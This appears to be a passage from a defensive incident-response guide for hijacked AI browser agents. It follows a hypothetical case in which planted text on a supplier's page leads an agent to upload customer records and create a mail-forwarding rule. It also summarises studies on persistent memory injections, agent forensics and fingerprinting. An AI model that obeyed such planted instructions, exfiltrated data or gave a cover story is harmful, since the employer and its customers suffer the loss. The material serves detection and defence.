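| Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach many Microsoft services | A few seconds to several minutes |

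ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the figures are a rough guide. Exchange matters most in the invoice case, and a five-minute delay there would be tolerable.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose access tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 (4.5%) supported continuous access evaluation. Those 33 include the main office applications, so the percentage understates how much of an ordinary employee's work is covered. But ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Storage or Azure Key Vault, where companies keep data and passwords, and outside companies have no public way to add it to their own applications.

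Even where a service supports continuous access evaluation (CAE), the program requesting the token determines whether it is used. ERNW often saw Microsoft's own programs request ordinary tokens instead. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) checked 30 days of sign-ins at one small organisation and found CAE tokens in use for SharePoint and two Microsoft portals, but not for Exchange. Administrators can run the same check by filtering the Entra sign-in log for "Is CAE Token".

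A browser agent uses the web versions of the programs. Of these, Microsoft lists Outlook, Teams and OneDrive as able to handle a rejected token, but not Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Guest accounts are not supported, which could matter if someone hijacks a contractor's agent.

The newer tokens can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft expects a notice to end them sooner. If the notice fails, a token issued at 08:30 on the Tuesday of the invoice case could work until 12:30 on Wednesday. Only 7 of the 33 services issued these long-lived tokens in ERNW's tests. A company can cut the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency in its access rules, which seems a sensible precaution.

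A team that wants to block the agent with a network location rule has to write the rule before the incident. Services enforced these rules instantly in every ERNW measurement, but Microsoft says that changes to them can take up to a day to apply. A location rule could keep out a cloud browser that connects from the vendor's addresses, but it wouldn't stop an agent in the employee's own browser, which connects from an approved network.

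### Shared signals between products

Microsoft's system is based on a public standard that other companies can also use. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one product sends signed security messages to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages, including session-revoked.

A session-revoked message contains the sender, the time, the subject and, optionally, a reason. The subject can be a single session or a combination such as one user on one device, which covers every session that matches both. If both products support that level of detail, a team could end the sessions on the finance employee's laptop and leave the phone signed in. The employee could still take calls and read messages during the response.

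A product that monitors employees' computers could send the message instead of the identity provider, which could save an analyst the time of opening another console. But the message only notifies the receiving service of a revocation, and the service still has to act on it. Google (2025) built its receiver to end the user's session automatically.

Support for the standard is still limited. The OpenID Foundation finalised it in September 2025, according to WorkOS. The foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that eight organisations took part in a test that October, and that Okta's product passed as both sender and receiver. Google still labels its receiver a beta. The test showed that different companies' products can exchange the messages, but it did not show how quickly they end a session at an ordinary customer.

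A product can also comply with the standard but lack the relevant feature, because the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) doesn't require products to support every use case. Buyers should therefore ask whether a product accepts session-revoked messages and what it does when it receives one.

### Connected apps and cloud browsers

An agent may be able to reach a company's data without the browser. If the employee has connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, for example, ChatGPT can read the files through tokens that its servers hold. Clearing the employee's browser data doesn't affect those tokens. An administrator has to remove the connection in the service that holds the data. In Google Workspace, the "Connected applications" list on the user's security page shows which apps have access, what each can reach and when the user granted access.

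Google warns that removing an app doesn't prevent the employee from signing in to it again, which restores the app's access. The administrator should therefore block the app for the whole investigation. Google lists application-specific passwords separately. These let older programs sign in without a second factor, and an administrator has to revoke each one.

Shared connections are easier to miss. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators have been able to set up a connection for a whole team, so members don't need to connect their own accounts. OpenAI says the connected account determines what a task can reach. If that account belongs to a manager or a shared mailbox, revoking the finance employee's sessions leaves the connection intact. The response team has to find out which account the agent used and either disable the connection or remove the employee's right to use it.

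A cloud browser must also be handled separately, because wiping the employee's computer does not delete the cookies on the vendor's servers. An identity provider that signs the user out everywhere should end its login session in the cloud browser too, but each application's cookie may survive, as it can on the laptop. The employee or the vendor should stop the cloud task and clear the saved sessions. Clearing cookies only on the laptop or only in the cloud browser could leave the agent with a working session in the other.

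### Why device-bound credentials don't stop a hijack

Device-bound session credentials are a newer defence against stolen cookies. The browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one on the computer. The website links the session to the public key and requires the browser to prove that it still has the private key (iTnews, *New account hijacking defences for Google Workspace and Chrome*). A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't supply that proof. Google made the feature generally available in Chrome on Windows in May and turned it on by default for Google Workspace users (Google, 2026).

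Applied to the incidents in this reference, the defence gives mixed results:

| Situation | Does the proof succeed? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the cookie to another computer | No | The website can reject the thief |
| A hijacked agent clicks in the employee's browser | Yes | No protection |
| A malicious extension controls the agent in that browser | Yes | No protection |
| A hijacked agent sends the cookie to an attacker | No, on the attacker's computer | The attacker can't use the copy, but the agent can continue |

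The hijacked agent passes because it is working in the right browser on the right computer. When it clicks a button, Chrome supplies the proof just as it would for the employee. The invoice case would have gone the same way with the feature on.

Device-bound credentials can still help with containment. If the protected session can't work on another device, a copied cookie is less of a concern after the team stops the agent. This applies only to websites that use the feature, so Google's support for it doesn't protect a file store run by another company.

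### The file store after 11:55

Suppose the identity administrator ends the employee's session at 11:55 in the invoice case. The mail service receives the notice and closes its session within five minutes. The file store never registered a logout address, so it receives no notice. The session cookie it issued to the employee at 08:30 has a fixed lifetime of 12 hours and stays valid until 20:30.

- Expiry: 08:30 + 12 hours = 20:30
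- Remaining access: 20:30 − 11:55 = 8 hours 35 minutes

Someone who checked only the identity provider's console would record the access as ending at 11:55. That morning, the agent submitted the customer file's contents three minutes after opening the file. At that pace, it could submit about 170 more files in 8 hours and 35 minutes.

That's an upper estimate, because the cookie does nothing unless someone or something uses it. If the agent has stopped and nobody has copied the cookie, the file store is safe for the moment. It could be exposed again if the employee restarts the task, a scheduled task starts in the same browser, or another agent reads the supplier's page. If the file store's owner ends the session at 12:05, the remaining access falls to ten minutes.

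The calculation also assumes a fixed expiry time. Some applications extend a session whenever the user is active, so an agent could keep its access to them well past 20:30. The inventory of agents should therefore record how long each application's sessions last, whether activity extends them and who can end them early.

### The order of containment

A team that moves quickly can destroy evidence or stop an employee from working. NHI Mgmt Group describes the second problem as a trade-off between rapid containment and the load on users and the helpdesk. Stopping one task disrupts very little, but a sign-out interrupts the employee on every device, and disabling the account can block mail for most of an hour.

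The risk to evidence depends on where the step takes effect. Revoking a session on a server generally leaves the browser's history and open pages in place. Clearing the browser may remove them. The team should therefore prefer the server-side step whenever it is available, and clear the browser later. This order works for most hijacks:

1. **Stop the task and switch the agent off for that employee.** A second person starts saving the agent trace at the same time.
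2. **Disable anything that is still sending data out.** In the invoice case that is the forwarding rule, which no session revocation affects.
3. **End the identity provider session and revoke the refresh tokens.** Until this is done, the browser can reopen any application session that the team closes.
4. **End the application sessions.** Start with the applications where the agent could do the most harm.
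5. **Close the other routes.** These include connected apps, scheduled tasks and the cloud browser's saved sessions.
6. **Test the old browser.** Someone should open each application there and confirm that it demands a new login.
7. **Save what the investigators need, then clear the browser's cookies.**
8. **Let the employee sign in again with the agent still off.** Change the password first if the agent may have seen it.

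The test in step 6 has to come before responders delete the cookies, because a browser without cookies will show a login page for every application, even if the old session is still valid on the server.

Two people can work through much of this list in parallel. In the invoice case, the analyst could guide the employee through stopping the task while the identity administrator prepares the sign-out and someone else calls the file store's owner. Nobody should delay step 3 because the owner hasn't answered.

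Some incidents require a different order. If a malicious extension controls the agent, the team should remove the extension first. If an application offers no way to end its sessions and the agent may still be using it, the team should clear the browser immediately and accept the loss of some evidence.

### Giving agents their own identities

Most of these difficulties arise because the agent and the employee share sessions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents separate identities, which would let the company disable the agent's account and leave the employee signed in. Application logs would also show which of the two had acted.

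The standards already allow a session-revoked message to identify an agent, because Cappalli and Tulshibagwale wrote their profile for "human or robotic users". Google has announced a dashboard where administrators can suspend an agent's automated flows or withdraw particular permissions, according to a summary on thenote.app. A feature that attributes actions to the agent was due in beta in August and September 2026. These controls cover flows within Google Workspace, which is a more limited problem than an agent that can click through any website.

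A separate identity helps only if the agent stops using the employee's cookies, because an agent working in the employee's signed-in browser can still act as the employee. The company would have to run the agent in a separate browser or profile and give it an account in each application it needs. That means more licences, more permissions to review and more accounts that somebody may forget to close. Some applications have no suitable type of account.

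Revoking an agent's access would also involve the delays that affect employee sessions. An agent's access token can keep working after responders decide to cancel it, and a file store that doesn't process logout messages for employees wouldn't process them for agents either. If several employees share one agent account, disabling it interrupts work for all of them.

The strongest reason for separate identities is that the company can give the agent less access from the start. In the invoice case, an agent account with access only to the accounting application and a folder of purchase orders could not have opened the customer file at 09:06 or created the forwarding rule at 09:11. That would have prevented the loss, whereas disabling the account at 11:48, however quickly, would have been more than two hours too late.

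Separate identities therefore make most sense for repeated tasks with predictable needs, such as reconciling invoices. They work less well for open-ended requests, because nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance. A simpler compromise for those requests is a separate browser profile, signed in only to the applications the task requires. The agent would still act under the employee's name, and many administrator commands would still sign the employee out everywhere. But the team could clear that profile without touching the employee's main browser, and the agent would have fewer sessions to misuse.

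## Reconstructing what the agent did

After ending the agent's sessions, the security team still has to find out how the agent used them. At 11:55 in the invoice case, the team knows about one forwarding rule but not yet about the customer file, the outside website or the text on the supplier's page. The records that could reveal them are on the employee's laptop, with the agent's vendor and in several applications, and some will disappear within hours.

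### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open tabs and the agent's window | What the screen showed when a responder looked | What it showed earlier | Until someone closes or reloads them |
| Saved copy of the malicious page | What the page contained when the team saved it | What the agent received earlier | The live page lasts until its owner or the attacker changes it |
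| Agent trace | The request, the content the model read and the actions it chose | Whether the application carried out each action | A day to several months, depending on the product |
| Vendor's audit export | Who signed in, who changed the agent's settings and often which conversations took place | Individual clicks, unless the export includes them | Depends on the plan and contract |
| Browser history and storage | Which pages the browser opened, and which extensions it had | Whether a person or an agent opened them | Weeks to months, unless someone clears them |
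| Network logs | Which outside sites the computer contacted and how much it sent | The contents, unless the company inspects encrypted traffic | Days to weeks |
| Application logs | Which account read or changed something | Whether a person or an agent did it | A month to a year, often depending on the licence |
| Identity provider logs | When and from where a session began, and when someone revoked it | What happened inside the applications | A week to several months |

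The agent trace is the most informative record, but it covers only the agent's actions, not whether they succeeded. It can contain a click on "Create rule" even though the mail service rejected the rule. The mail service's log can show that the rule exists, but not who clicked. An investigator with both records can connect the click to the result.

The most perishable evidence comes first:

1. **Capture the screen.** The employee takes screenshots of the agent's window and the open tabs, and saves the open pages without reloading them.
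2. **Call the vendor.** It should suspend deletion of the trace for that account. This takes one phone call, so a second person can make it at the same time.
3. **Copy the agent's local logs.** Do this before anyone restarts the program, since some programs delete old logs when they start.
4. **Save a fresh copy of the suspicious page.** Use a browser that has no agent and no signed-in accounts.
5. **Copy the browser profile.** It contains the history, stored data and list of extensions. The copy has to come before the team clears the cookies.
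6. **Export the network logs.** Companies often keep these only briefly because they are so large.
7. **Export the application and identity provider logs.** They usually last longest, but the team should check the expiry date of each one on the first day.

A fresh copy of the page may not contain the malicious text, because the attacker may have removed it or the website may show it only to visitors that look like agents. The trace is therefore better evidence of what the model received. The browser profile is worth copying even if the employee cleared the browser's data before reporting the incident, since fragments of deleted data often remain on the disk for a while. The copy needs protection because it can contain session cookies that still work.

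For each item, the team should record who copied it, when, and from where. They should also calculate a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that would almost certainly be different if the file were later changed.

Investigators also need to put the records on a common clock. In winter, the German office is one hour ahead of UTC, the international reference time, and New York is five hours behind it. The forwarding rule that appears at 09:11 in the German mail console could therefore appear at 08:11 in the vendor's trace and at 03:11 on an American administrator's screen. An investigator who missed this might conclude that the agent had finished long before anyone created the rule. Converting every timestamp to UTC removes the time zone differences, and comparing one event that appears in two logs shows whether their clocks differ by a few seconds or minutes.

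### What vendors export about browser actions

For an investigator, the main difference between vendors' exports is whether they include the agent's actions in the browser or only the conversation around them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the Atlas browser sent no logs to the Compliance API, which companies use to export their ChatGPT records. It also had no feed to security teams' log-collection software or to the tools lawyers use to search company records. OpenAI warned that its retention rules for Enterprise customers might not cover agent activity.

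An Atlas incident discovered now is even harder to investigate. OpenAI told users that their browsing history would not move to another browser automatically, so the best local evidence may be an old Atlas profile on the employee's Mac, if nobody has deleted it.

Atlas's successors are part of ChatGPT, which has better general records. OpenAI says its Compliance Platform gives Enterprise and Edu customers logs and metadata from their ChatGPT workspace. In December 2025, the company added log files that become available within minutes and cannot be altered after export, including separate logs for administrators' changes, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent. The exported message logs include chats that employees have locked with a PIN.

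A message log should give an investigator the employee's request and the agent's final answer, but it may not contain every page and click in between. In its release notes from 10 September to 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced audit logs for changes to Codex policies, but no log of individual browser actions.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a single settings page where administrators control the desktop app's browser, the agent's use of Chrome and its use of desktop programs. An investigator can therefore check the policy logs to see whether someone loosened the rules shortly before an incident.

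Where to look for local evidence also depends on the product. According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser keeps its own browser state, so investigators can't use Chrome's history to tell what the agent did there. The Chrome extension works in the employee's own tabs, so the pages it opens should appear in Chrome's history alongside those the employee opened. With the cloud browser, the employee's computer may have little more than the chat, so investigators need the vendor's records.

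Other vendors' products show the employee some of the agent's work. Gemini in Chrome has its work log, and Copilot Cowork posts updates in the chat. A display for the employee is not necessarily a record that an administrator can export, and it may leave out failed actions or the text of the pages. A company that uses either of these, or Claude in Chrome or Comet, should ask the vendor what it keeps and then check the answer. The check takes less than an hour: give the agent a harmless task on a test account, export everything available and look for these items:

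| Item in the export | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The employee's exact request | It sets the limits of what the employee asked for |
| The page text or screenshot that the model received | It may be the only copy of the planted text |
| Full web addresses, including everything after the question mark | An agent can leak data in an address |
| Each click and typed entry, with its time | The investigator can match them with application logs |
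| Approval prompts, answers and blocked actions | They show what the employee saw |
| The browser that the agent used | It determines which cookies were available |
| The model and product version | Both can change between the incident and the investigation |

Until a product passes this test, the company should plan as if the product's export contains only the conversation. The company should repeat the test after major updates and note how long each item remains available.

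### What the OpenClaw study found

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is the most detailed public study of the traces an agent leaves. It examines OpenClaw, which is a different kind of product from an enterprise browser agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and it can control a browser, send email and run commands.

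The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it might store data. They then installed it on a Linux virtual machine and performed actions such as setting it up and sending it requests. After each action, they saved a copy of the whole disk and compared it with the previous copy to see which files had been created, changed, renamed or deleted. They then checked the contents of those files against what they had asked the agent to do.

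They sorted the traces into five classes. The last column of the table applies each class to a browser agent.

| Class | Question it answers | Example from OpenClaw | Counterpart for a browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent decide? | Reasoning text stored with its messages | Reasoning summaries, if the vendor exports them |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Model settings, permissions and older copies of both | Product version, administrator's policies and signed-in sessions |
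| Knowledge and recall | What did the agent know? | Daily memory files and a profile of the user | Saved memories and text from earlier pages |
| Communication | Who told the agent what? | Messages and attachments | The request, the pages it read and the approval prompts |
| Actions and effects | What did the agent do? | A record of each tool call, paired with its result | Clicks and typed text, matched with application logs |

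Gruber and Hilgert checked the classes against two earlier studies, one of Microsoft's AutoGen framework and one of ChatGPT's mobile app. Everything AI-specific in those studies fitted into the classes. That is encouraging, but they did not examine AutoGen or the ChatGPT app themselves.

OpenClaw's fullest record is the session transcript, which combines messages, reasoning and actions in one file. Deleting a session only renames this file, so an investigator can still read it. The separate runtime logs are much easier to lose, because OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours when it starts or when someone changes its logging settings. An employee who restarts a misbehaving agent the next morning could therefore destroy evidence.

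The study's file locations don't carry over to commercial browser agents, which may keep much of their record on the vendor's servers, but several of its warnings do. A transcript can contain steps that the user never saw, so a step's presence there doesn't show that the employee knew about it. OpenClaw can also start a helper agent, and the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user". An investigator who took that label literally could blame the employee for the main agent's request. If the logs contain an action that the transcript lacks, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

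The study also found that OpenClaw doesn't permanently store the complete input the model received at each step. An investigator has to piece it together from messages, memory files and settings, any of which may have changed since. With a browser agent, the web pages may also have changed, which is why the export test covers the page text.

The results are limited because Gruber and Hilgert tested one version on one operating system, looked only at files on the disk and did not measure how long the traces last. But a company can use their method of comparing disk copies on a test computer during a drill to see what its own agent leaves behind.

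### Was it the employee, the agent or someone else?

Attribution means deciding whether the user, the agent or an outside attacker caused a recorded action. For the forwarding rule, an investigator has to find out which session sent the request, whether a person or an agent was operating the browser at that moment, and what led the agent to act. The mail service's log identifies the account and may identify the session, but it can't show who or what was operating the browser, or why the agent acted.

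If the trace is missing, fingerprinting might show whether an agent was at work. Fingerprinting means recognising a visitor from technical details and habits, such as the browser's settings or the way the mouse moves. Three studies from 2026 tested it on AI agents:

- Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, had six kinds of agent visit a specially built website, with 30 runs each. They compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.
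- Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, collected 1,383 visits by six agents, older automation tools and human users.
- Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran seven agents 1,000 times each on flight-booking, shopping and forum pages, and compared them with 56 students.

Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of each visitor type that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

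| Study | Best result | Result with less to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100% accuracy over whole visits | F1 just over 0.60 after three requests |
| Fayolle and colleagues | F1 of 0.993 with all signals | F1 of 0.791 with only the network address and connection set-up |
| Wang and colleagues | F1 of 1.000 with browser details and behaviour | F1 of 0.63 with behaviour alone, on a task absent from the training data |

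Fayolle and colleagues used only the network address, the connection set-up and the browser's settings. The high scores in the other two studies come largely from how visitors behaved on the page. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each target, while people's pointers travelled across the page. ChatGPT's agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Claude's extension normally filled a text field in one step, and when told to type, it left less than a millisecond between keystrokes.

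These behaviors depend more on the product and version than on the brand. The Claude and ChatGPT agents that Kang and colleagues tested entered text one key at a time, but a fingerprint from one study could fail on another product from the same vendor, or on the same product after an update.

The bigger obstacle is that ordinary applications don't record the mouse movements, key presses or dozens of browser settings that scripts on the test websites captured. A mail service's log may contain only the time, the account, the network address, the browser's name and the action. Using the network address alone, Fayolle and colleagues reached an F1 of just 0.540.

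Agents in an employee's own browser are the hardest to recognise from the remaining network signals. They share the employee's network address, and Claude's extension had the same connection patterns as a person using Chrome on the same laptop. Cloud agents were easier to recognise. ChatGPT's could be identified perfectly from its connection set-up, and it also signed its requests with two identifying headers. Application logs that include those headers would be good evidence of a cloud agent, but Wang and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary and that some agents, including Comet, did not do it.

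Agents' short visits to each application are another difficulty. An agent that creates a forwarding rule may send the mail service only a few requests, and with so few, the classifier by Kang and colleagues scored little better than 0.60. Their human baseline also came from a single laptop belonging to the researchers, so some signals might have identified the laptop rather than the people. However, accuracy stayed at 100% after they removed the features most likely to reveal the machine, because behaviour alone separated the groups.

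None of the studies tried to distinguish a hijacked agent from one following its user's instructions. In the invoice case, a perfect fingerprint would establish that an agent created the rule. But the employee had asked an agent to work that morning, so the investigator would still need to know why the agent created the rule.

### Finding the text that caused an action

The simplest method is to search the agent's input for distinctive values from its actions. Suppose the forwarding rule sends mail to an address that appears on the supplier's page and nowhere else in the agent's input before 09:11. The agent is very unlikely to have invented that address by chance. This search needs no AI model, and anyone can repeat it. It can fail if the planted text splits the address into pieces or tells the agent to fetch it from another page, so the investigator should also search for fragments and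 check every page the agent opened.

If no value matches, the investigator can test the model. The basic idea is to remove one passage from the saved input and measure how much less likely the model becomes to choose the same action:

effect of a passage = P(action | full input) − P(action | input without the passage)

As a hypothetical example, if the model searches for customer lists in 80% of trials with the supplier's page and in 1% without it, the page raises the search rate by 79 percentage points.

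This test fails if the attacker repeats the instruction. Suppose the instruction appears twice, and the rate is 80% with either copy or both, and zero with neither. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each copy scores zero even though together they caused the action. Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. Each copy adds 80 percentage points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each scores 40.

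Testing every combination of 20 passages would take 2²⁰ trials, or about a million, and a long web page has far more than 20 passages. TracLLM, an academic tool, reduces the work by scoring groups of passages, dropping the groups with little effect and splitting the rest into smaller ones. PromptLocate, another academic tool, looks for the injection itself. It divides the text into segments, finds those that contain injected instructions and then looks for the data that belongs with them.

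The two approaches can identify different passages, because a passage can look like an injection without having influenced the agent, and a false statement that looks harmless can cause the action. An investigator with access to both would benefit from using PromptLocate's approach to find suspicious passages and a removal test to check whether they influenced the agent. Checkers such as Path-Aligned Attribution, which trace an action to its sources before the agent performs it, could also provide a useful record if the company saves their output.

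Few companies can run a removal test on a commercial agent by themselves, because the test requires the complete input, the same model and enough trials to measure a difference. The vendor may be the only party that can meet all three requirements, so a company requesting its help should ask it to preserve the model version as well as the trace.

### Reruns and the agent's own explanation

An investigator can't establish what an agent did by giving it the same request again, because it may act differently the second time. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control, but OpenClaw still behaved differently from run to run. When they asked it for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks.

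They attribute this to three causes: the model chooses its output partly at random, the input that the software assembles for it differs slightly between runs, and outside services return different responses. Ordinary parts of the software, such as its settings files, behaved consistently. What the model wrote and which tools it chose were unpredictable, and these are what an investigator of a hijack cares about.

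A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the planted text didn't hijack the agent. If the text works in one run out of ten, the chance that 20 independent reruns all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A successful rerun shows that the text can hijack the agent, which makes a hijack at 09:04 more plausible but doesn't prove it. Any rerun should use a test account with invented data, since it could otherwise repeat the theft.

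Asking the agent why it acted is unreliable because its answer is new text that the model generates from the conversation, which may still contain the planted instructions. Those instructions could include a cover story. The question could also prompt the agent to continue the attacker's task, so nobody should ask it in the original session.

Reasoning that the agent recorded at the time is better evidence than an explanation it gives later, because the investigator's question can't have influenced it. But Gruber and Hilgert note that several major vendors provide only a summary of the model's reasoning, and that studies have found reasoning models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers. A summary that mentions an instruction on the supplier's page is a good reason to examine that page, but investigators can't rule out a page just because the summary doesn't mention an instruction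 on it.

### The invoice timeline

A timeline is easier to trust if it separates what the records contain from what the team has concluded. Four grades are enough:

- **Recorded:** one record contains the event.
- **Corroborated:** at least two independent records agree on it. Two exports from the same vendor database count as one.
- **Inferred:** no record contains the fact, but the evidence supports it better than the alternatives.
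- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle it.

Suppose the team saves the supplier's page at 11:58, exports the trace at 12:30 and receives the network log at 13:05. Its timeline might then look like this:

| Time | Finding | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The employee asks the agent to reconcile the invoice | Corroborated | Trace, and the employee's account before seeing it |
| 09:03 | The agent opens the supplier's page | Corroborated | Trace and browser history |
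| 09:03 | The page contains planted text | Corroborated | Page text in the trace, and the copy saved at 11:58 |
| 09:04 | The agent searches the mailbox for customer lists | Recorded | The search words appear only in the trace; the mail log just says "mailbox searched" |
| 09:06 | The agent opens a file with 1,200 customer records | Corroborated | Trace and file store log |
| 09:09 | The agent submits customer records to an outside website | Corroborated | Trace, and an upload to that site in the network log |
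| 09:09 | The upload contains all 1,200 records | Inferred | The trace cuts off long form entries, but the upload is slightly larger than the file |
| 09:11 | The agent creates the forwarding rule | Corroborated | Trace and mail log |
| 09:04–09:11 | The planted text caused these actions | Inferred | Both outside addresses appear in that text and nowhere earlier in the agent's input |
| 09:11–11:51 | The rule forwards 38 messages before an administrator disables it | Recorded | Mail service's message log |
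| 09:11–12:05 | The agent opens no other customer files | Inferred | Neither the trace nor the file store log contains another one |
| Before 09:03 | Someone puts the text on the supplier's page | Unknown | The supplier's server logs might show who did it |
| After 09:09 | Someone reads or copies the customer records | Unknown | The outside website's operator has the relevant logs |

The evidence also weakens the other explanations. The trace contains the agent's click at the moment the rule was created, which makes a thief with a stolen cookie less likely. An agent that overstepped without outside instructions would have had no reason to choose the two addresses in the planted text. The employee's request mentions only the invoice, which counts against deliberate misuse, although the employee could still have helped to plant the text. A malicious extension could have inserted the text into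 the page on that computer alone. The copy saved from a different browser makes this unlikely, but it remains possible until someone has checked the browser's list of extensions.

The finding that the agent opened no other files depends on what the file store's log records. If it records downloads but not previews, the agent could have previewed other files without leaving an entry. The team should test this by previewing a harmless file and checking whether an entry appears.

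At 12:30, the team finds the first sign of the customer file in the trace. At 13:05, it confirms the upload in the network log and raises the incident from level 3 to level 4. The team records both times because it had reason to suspect the loss at 12:30 but didn't have confirmation from an independent source until 13:05.

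## Undoing the damage and returning the agent to service

By 13:05 in the invoice case, the team has built a timeline and ended the agent's sessions, but neither step reverses what the agent did. Some of the agent's changes could still let the attacker back in or lead to the agent being hijacked again when it returns to service.

### What outlasts the sessions

Ending a session stops new requests from that browser but leaves every changed setting and piece of saved text in place. The team should copy each item before removing it, because it is also evidence.

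| What may remain | Where to look | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in the agent's memory | Saved memories and any instruction files the agent reads | Delete everything saved since the agent first read the planted text |
| Scheduled tasks | The agent's task list, including tasks shared with colleagues | Delete any that nobody can explain |
| Forwarding rules | The mailbox's rules, forwarding address and delegates | Delete the rule, then send a test message |
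| Sharing links | The file store's log of sharing changes | Withdraw the link and check whether anyone opened it |
| Newly approved apps | Lists of connected apps at the identity provider and in each application | Remove the app's access and block it |
| Account-recovery details | Recovery addresses, phone numbers and second-factor devices | Confirm each one with the employee by phone and remove the rest |
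| Site approvals | The agent's permission settings | Revoke those the task didn't need |
| Planted text in company documents | A search of files, mail and internal pages for phrases and addresses from the text | Remove the text and find out which agents have read it |

Account recovery settings are easy to overlook. An attacker who controls the recovery address can reset the password weeks later, and applications outside the central login often have their own recovery settings.

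Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) notes that Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can run scheduled tasks unattended, and that its working environment has been on Anthropic's servers by default since July. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* points to a settings page that lists the sites set to "always allow" and the permission history.

The order of removal matters when several copies of the planted text exist. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that deleting a malicious email does not remove the memory it has already created, and that an ordinary rollback can bring planted text back. The team should therefore clean the documents and the memory before any agent reads them again, and restore only from copies made before the first exposure. In the invoice case, that means copies made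 before 09:03, or earlier if the agent had visited the supplier's page on a previous day.

### Injections stored in memory

Memory is hard to clean because agents rewrite it. In a University of Washington article on the browser study, Roesner said that some agents mixed information from different websites, probably while compressing what they had stored. An agent might reject an instruction on a web page but follow it later, when its memory no longer shows where the instruction came from. A search for the attacker's exact words could miss the rewritten version.

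In July 2026, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, including Roesner, measured what planted memories can do in *Bad Memory*. They tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each. Both agents keep instructions and preferences in plain-text files. They load some at the start of every session and open others when a task seems to need them.

The researchers built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, planted a malicious instruction in one of the files, and gave the agent an ordinary task that didn't mention it. They tested three such instructions: to make every new program print the user's private key, to use a software package with known security holes, and to recommend a particular credit card in any answer about money.

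| Model | Added the key-printing code | Installed the unsafe package | Recommended the card | Planted text still there after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

Each success rate comes from ten trials. The last column averages results across the three goals in a longer test, which had an unrelated session between two similar tasks.

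Opus 4.7 never added the key-printing code, but it left the instruction in the file every time. In one example it recognised the credit-card rule as an injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. If the user doesn't answer, a weaker model that reads the file later may obey the rule. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it accepted the instruction to do so and in one example moved that instruction into the main instruction file, which loads in every session. A team that finds planted text in one file therefore has to search the others.

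In the longer test, Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last sessions. The researchers think the model became less suspicious because the code from the first session was already in a program. Responders should therefore also check whatever the agent wrote while it was hijacked.

The researchers planted the text by hand, and their early attempts to make the agents save it from outside content mostly failed. They tested coding agents, whose memory files the user can open, whereas a browser agent's memory may be on the vendor's servers. Both vendors have since released newer models. The study is good evidence that planted memory is dangerous once it exists, but it is not good evidence of how often a web page can create it.

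OpenAI says its Codex extension doesn't use saved memories in the browser while the Memories setting is off. The setting should stay off until someone has read the saved memories. If the team can't tell which ones are sound, it should delete every memory saved since the first exposure. The employee would then only have to re-enter some preferences.

### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person restoring it must have the right to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts actions into five classes, but a response team can manage with three groups.

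| Group | Example | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be undone exactly | A sharing link that no outsider has opened | Withdraw the link | A log entry |
| Can only be offset | A payment, or an email that places an order | Ask the bank to recall the payment; cancel the order | Fees, delay and a recipient who has read the first message |
| Cannot be undone | Customer records sent to an outsider | Ask for deletion and limit the misuse | Whatever the recipient copied or remembers |

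Responders may be able to undo only some of an action's effects. Withdrawing a sharing link prevents further access, but it can't reverse the disclosure if an outsider has already opened the link. If the agent emailed an order with a confidential attachment, a second email can cancel the order but can't take back the attachment.

The sorting takes judgement. When Sufi rated 148 agent tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the paper's draft list, and 67 of the other 73 were in a more severe class. A team that can't agree on a class should assume the more severe one until it has checked.

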